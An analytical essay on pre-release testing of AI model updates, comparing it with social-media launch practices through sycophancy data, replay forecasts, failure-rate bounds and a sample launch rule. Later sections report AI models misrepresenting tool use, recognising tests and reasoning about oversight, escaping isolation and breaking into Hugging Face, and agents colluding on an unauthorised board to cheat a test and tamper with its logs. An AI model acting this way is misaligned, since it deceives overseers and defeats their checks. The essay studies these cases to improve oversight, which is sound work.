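Sycophancy hadn't disappeared by 2026. In three tests by Naveed and Fain, GPT-5.4-mini without added instructions took the user's side in 72% to 80% of the questions, compared with 50% for a neutral model. They tested a small model outside ChatGPT, so the version in ChatGPT may behave differently. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic than older ones.

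To show that its new check works, OpenAI would have to publish a new model's low sycophancy score along with the previous model's score on the same prompts, the limit it had set beforehand, and any case in which it held back a model for exceeding that limit.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo in which one goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but users also returned more often when they were given HH.

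More of OpenAI's internal results may become public through the courts, as Meta's did. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued OpenAI that October, and many of the claims resemble those against Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The records could show how large HH's advantage in the A/B test was, and what the testers wrote about it before the launch.

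## What carries over to testing an AI model before release

OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o rollback didn't specify who could stop a launch or what test result would require stopping it. The platforms' record helps answer both questions, though it supports some checks better than others. The nine steps below are a procedure for evaluating a model update, each graded by how well the platforms' experience transfers.

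| Step | Platform evidence behind it | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what the training signal will reward | Facebook's MSI forecast missed posts that start arguments | Strong |
| 2. Choose guardrail behaviours and their limits before seeing results | Facebook's reviewers ruled out a "material" loss of MSI, with no published threshold | Partial |
| 3. Replay real conversations with the new model | Replayed logs show a feed's new order but not how people react to it | Partial |
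| 4. Answer expert testers' objections in writing | A Facebook employee's early worry about angry reactions proved right | Partial |
| 5. Release in stages and keep a small holdout | TikTok left 10% of US users without a protection | Partial |
| 6. Measure outcomes other than ratings | YouTube tuned for watch time, then judged the result by watch time | Strong |
| 7. Name one person who answers for overrides | Facebook's safety changes needed approval from several departments | Strong |
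| 8. Give outsiders access | Meta changed its feed in the middle of an academic experiment | Strong |
| 9. Choose a result that triggers a rollback | Users said in 2018 that their feeds had got worse, and no rule required a response | Weak |

The strong grades mostly concern how companies behave. Executives who don't want to lose visits face the same temptation whether the product is a feed or a chatbot. The other grades reflect differences in the technology, since an AI model can detect that it is being tested, and it can do damage before it has any users.

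### The forecast and the limit

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot update to win more approval from users and expects it to handle 100 million conversations in its first month. The team should forecast which answers users will like but the company won't. For example, someone tired of a medicine's side effects may be glad to read that stopping it is a brave decision. So the team predicts the update will more often encourage people to stop taking prescribed medicine without suggesting they ask a doctor or pharmacist.

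Forecasting carries over well to AI models because training pushes a model toward whatever earns approval, much as MSI pushed publishers toward whatever earned points. The team can check the forecast before training by collecting a few hundred pairs of answers that the approval signal and medical experts rank differently, then reading the answer in each pair that the signal scores higher.

The team then sets a limit of one such failure per 100,000 conversations, or 1,000 failures in the first month. The team can't use statistics to determine whether that limit is right, so it sets the limit before seeing any results.

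Limits on behaviour carry over only partly, because a model can misbehave in ways that nobody thought to list. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search, a behaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking".

A limit also needs a number. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies show their safeguards work before building models beyond agreed thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a company would pass the check.

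### Replaying real conversations

A platform that replays its logs has to estimate how people would have reacted to posts they never saw. An AI company has an easier task because the new model can write an actual answer, and a grader can judge whether that answer is dangerous without knowing what the user would have typed next.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. Engineers take recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and delete the old model's last answer. They then have the new model write a replacement and count how often it misbehaves. After release, the company can check the forecast against the model's actual behavior.

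In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested such forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they committed to predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use, though they had improved the method after the model's release. Across the releases they studied, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

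Replay had mixed results against simpler methods. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 using OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it chooses because they caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, replay was only slightly better than assuming that nothing would change, coming closer to the true rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on behaviours that changed a lot, which matter most for a launch decision.

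The largest error shows the danger of relying on replay alone. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the true rate was 35.2. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the forecast, even though its true rate was more than three times the limit. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

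Agents, meaning models that act through tools, are harder to replay. An agent that edits files or sends messages could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict while the test is running. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools instead, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the code, the original session and records of earlier tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

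Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts from public chats. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to notice a tenfold increase in a fault, but not to enforce a tight limit.

### What 1,000 clean conversations can prove

Suppose the company replays 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of the dangerous medical advice. If the true failure rate is p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of finding none is

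(1 − p)^1000

A model that fails in 0.3% of conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 test conversations without a failure. A test with no failures in 1,000 conversations therefore still allows a true rate near 0.3%, using the usual 95% bound, which would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million conversations. The true rate may well be far lower, but this test can't show it. For any large number of conversations n with no failures, the bound is about 3 ÷ n.

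| Conversations without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The company's limit would therefore require 300,000 clean replays. Testing for much stricter limits this way isn't practical. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

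The company can do better by choosing which conversations to replay. Suppose one in 500 conversations mentions prescribed medicine, or 200,000 in the first month. The limit of 1,000 failures then allows failures in 0.5% of them. If the company replays 1,000 of these conversations, the bounds are as follows.

| Failures found | Highest plausible rate | Failures in the first month | Within the limit? |
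|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 600 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 950 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63% | about 1,260 | No |

The same number of replays that proved almost nothing before is now enough for a useful test, and doctors can read all 1,000 answers in 50 hours, at three minutes each. An update that fails in 0.5% of these conversations would pass about 4% of the time, while one that fails in 0.05% would pass about 91% of the time.

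The filter that picks out the conversations is the weak point. If someone writes that they have "finally binned the little white ones", for example, the filter may not recognise that they mean medicine. An automated grader should therefore also check a large random sample of all conversations. The company should use only one conversation per user, because it learns much less from a hundred conversations with the same person than from a hundred with different people.

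### Objections, outcomes and a staged release

Testers may notice a fault that nobody measured, as some did with GPT-4o. Requiring the product team to answer objections in writing gives the company something specific to check. If a tester writes, "It praises people for stopping treatment," the team must reply with a test result or a reason to accept the risk. An objection that turns out to be wrong delays the launch by a few days.

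The platform evidence for this step is selective, because journalists and lawyers have little reason to quote employees whose predictions of disaster were wrong. Model testers have one advantage over Facebook's staff: they can question the product directly, and ask the same question in 50 different ways if something seems suspicious.

Staged release works better for chatbots in one respect. Most people talk to a chatbot alone, so users with the new version have little effect on those with the old one. The difference between the two groups should therefore be closer to the full effect of a launch than it would be on Facebook.

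But people also adapt after launch. Once everyone has a model, users share prompts that get past its safeguards. They have less reason to look for such prompts during a trial on 1% of users.

Developers can keep a small holdout group on the old version for several months to measure slow effects, such as whether people come to rely on the chatbot for decisions they used to discuss with friends. But if the update fixes a known danger, everyone should get it, for the reasons TikTok's backtest showed.

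In the medicine example, users' ratings are almost useless as a measure because the update was trained to earn them. The company could instead ask users a week later whether they had stopped a medicine and whether they had spoken to a doctor first. It must keep those answers out of training, because if engineers reward the model for good survey answers, the survey is no longer independent and the company needs a different check.

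### A launch rule for the example

The company could write the following rule before anyone runs a test.

1. The update may encourage a user to stop prescribed medicine without suggesting medical advice in at most 0.5% of conversations about such medicine.
2. Doctors read the update's answers in 1,000 replayed conversations of this kind. With two or more failures, the launch stops.
3. The launch also waits until the product team has answered every tester's objection in writing, and someone outside the team has accepted the answers.
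4. The update goes to 1% of users until it has handled 2,000 conversations about medicine, which takes about a month. Reviewers check those that users have agreed to share.
5. After the fifth confirmed failure, or a single report of serious injury, engineers restore the last version that passed the same test. They don't need a meeting first.
6. One named executive may override any of these points by signing a dated reason. The company's board and an outside assessor receive it the same day.

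The fifth point needs a failure threshold that catches bad updates without often stopping good ones. Suppose the threshold is five failures and reviewers can see all 2,000 conversations. An update at the 0.5% limit would produce 10 failures on average, and has about a 97% chance of reaching the threshold. An update with a tenth of that failure rate would produce one on average, and has less than a 1% chance of reaching it. If users share only half of the conversations, the chance of catching the bad update falls to about 56%, so the trial has to run for twice as long.

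Restoring a version that passed the same test avoids the problem with the GPT-4o rollback, which brought back a version that was also too sycophantic.

The sixth point transfers well because it concerns people. Facebook's executives could override a check in a meeting without giving a public reason, and executives at an AI company can do the same. A signature and a date at least let a later reader see who accepted the risk and what they knew.

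The rollback trigger has the weakest support. The platforms' record contains no clear case in which a company set a trigger for harm in advance and then acted on it. Any such trigger also allows some harm before it takes effect, in this case dangerous advice to five people. A pharmacist might correct that advice in time, but restoring an old model can't undo other mistakes, such as an agent publishing a customer's private files.

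### When a model recognises the test

A language model can respond differently when a prompt shows signs of being a test, whereas a ranking formula gives a post the same score whether or not anyone is running an experiment. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the prompts it classifies as real use and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies every test prompt correctly, the company could run a million of them without seeing a failure.

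Evaluators were checking for a version of this problem in 2025. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, examined GPT-5 before its release and had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes deliberate underperformance as unlikely, though the review found many cases of cheating. METR's confidence depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, much as the academics who studied Meta's 2020 election feeds depended on what Meta told them.

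In 2026, Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell evaluations from real use. They gave separate copies of the model complete conversations and asked which of the two each came from. They also counted how often the original model had reasoned about being overseen. Two of the evaluation sets tested for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend, and for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task.

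| Where the conversation came from | Identified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 62% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29% |

These figures don't prove that GPT-5.2 behaved better because it recognised a test. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about that while answering, and many of the clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question. But monitors more often judged that reasoning about being tested had affected the model's decisions in the scheming and reward-hacking tests than in replayed conversations. A good score on those tests is therefore weaker evidence than a good score on replays.

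Replayed conversations look real because people had them, but they only cover situations that users have already created. A developer can't replay the first time an agent gets access to a power company's control system. It has to invent that situation, and the invented details may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the reasoning is honest and legible. In 27% of the scheming tests, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the separate copies identified the tests far more often when asked. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out important steps or learn to hide their intent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

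### Harm before any launch

An AI model can do damage while its developer is testing it, whereas a new ranking weight can't hurt anyone while it runs only on past logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

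The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. A review before public release would never have examined it. This is the best reason to think the comparison with social media is misleading, because a procedure tied to launches can begin too late.

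OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear power stations. In those industries, a company has to show that a design is safe before using it, whereas social media platforms routinely launch a change to a few users and measure the harm.

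The aviation comparison suits severe harms better, but engineers know most of the ways a wing can break, while each new level of AI capability may bring behaviour that nobody has seen. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty. For flattery or bad medical advice, the platforms remain the closer comparison, because those harms build up over millions of ordinary conversations and the company earns money from the same users who are harmed.

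A live trial is unacceptable for testing risks such as help with a biological weapon, where one success could be a catastrophe. The calculation from 1,000 clean conversations fails there too, because it assumes that future users resemble past ones, whereas an attacker searches for a prompt that works. If each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, software that makes 100,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

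For such harms, a company has to test the model in isolation to find out whether it has the dangerous ability. If it does, skilled attackers should try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model the company placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model in this category needs safeguards during development even if the company does not plan to release it.

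### OpenAI's reviews in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the three stages the company now takes a model through from training to release. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model. 日本時事新聞 gives the details.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside an isolated system | Isolation and monitoring |
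| Internal use | Employees, in their daily work | The model's own training, automated filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Anyone with access to the product | The model's own training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

In the middle stage, internal use, an AI model can reach the internet and its developer's Slack messages and source code. This stage has no real equivalent on a social platform, where employees who try a new feed before launch can see some bad posts. OpenAI treats giving a model this kind of access as a major increase in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests how the model behaves and how well people can monitor it, partly by replaying employees' earlier coding sessions. For its most capable models, it adds tests by outsiders before public release.

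This comes close to several of the nine steps, and it starts earlier than they would. How overrides work in practice is less clear. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That arrangement resembles Facebook's, in which specialists ran the test and executives decided. Outsiders could see how much weight the specialists' advice carries if OpenAI published a yearly count of rejected recommendations, with the reasons.

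On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the agent. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. In September, most of the delay seems to have come before that decision, so the more important improvement is that OpenAI's systems now stop the work automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. This is a trigger of the kind in step nine, and much stronger than the platforms' record would suggest. It works because reaching the internet is easy to define. To set a similar trigger for excessive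 flattery, a company would first have to choose a measure and a limit.

### Outside investigators and the October dismissals

After the July break-in, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on its premises. The opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

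Greenblatt (2026) summarises a case in which about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate systems used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in their cybersecurity test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. An ordinary evaluation reports a score, which the agents were trying to manipulate, so only people who could read the agents' messages and reasoning could discover this.

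OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, and the investigators looked mostly at those dates. Its security staff had begun responding to trouble with the same internal service on 5 July. The narrower scope may have been sensible for six days of work, but OpenAI chose it, and critics of Meta had objected to that company having the same kind of control over the 2020 election studies.

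A dispute over outside access followed. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their fear that the company's statements had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

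ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

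Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a written rule while doing work the company had asked them to do. A company has legitimate secrets, and an evaluator may receive details that would help an attacker. But an evaluator who hears only what managers approve can't tell what is missing. Korbak, who was involved in the dispute, had also helped build one of OpenAI's own checks as a main contributor to the replay study.

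Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The company can reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in advance what staff may share and giving someone outside the management line the power to settle disagreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, does some of this. It names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors who will work inside the company, and its protocols cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

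These assessors still need OpenAI's invitation, which a public body with legal powers would not. OpenAI itself has called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they regulate. Large companies can afford assessors more easily than new competitors can. A law could limit this effect by applying only to developers of the most capable models. It would also have to let assessors review launch decisions about models' ordinary behaviour. An assessor testing only for catastrophic risks, such as help with designing weapons, would have had no reason to stop HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Access to the A/B results, the testers' comments and the record of who approved the launch might have allowed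 an assessor to stop it.
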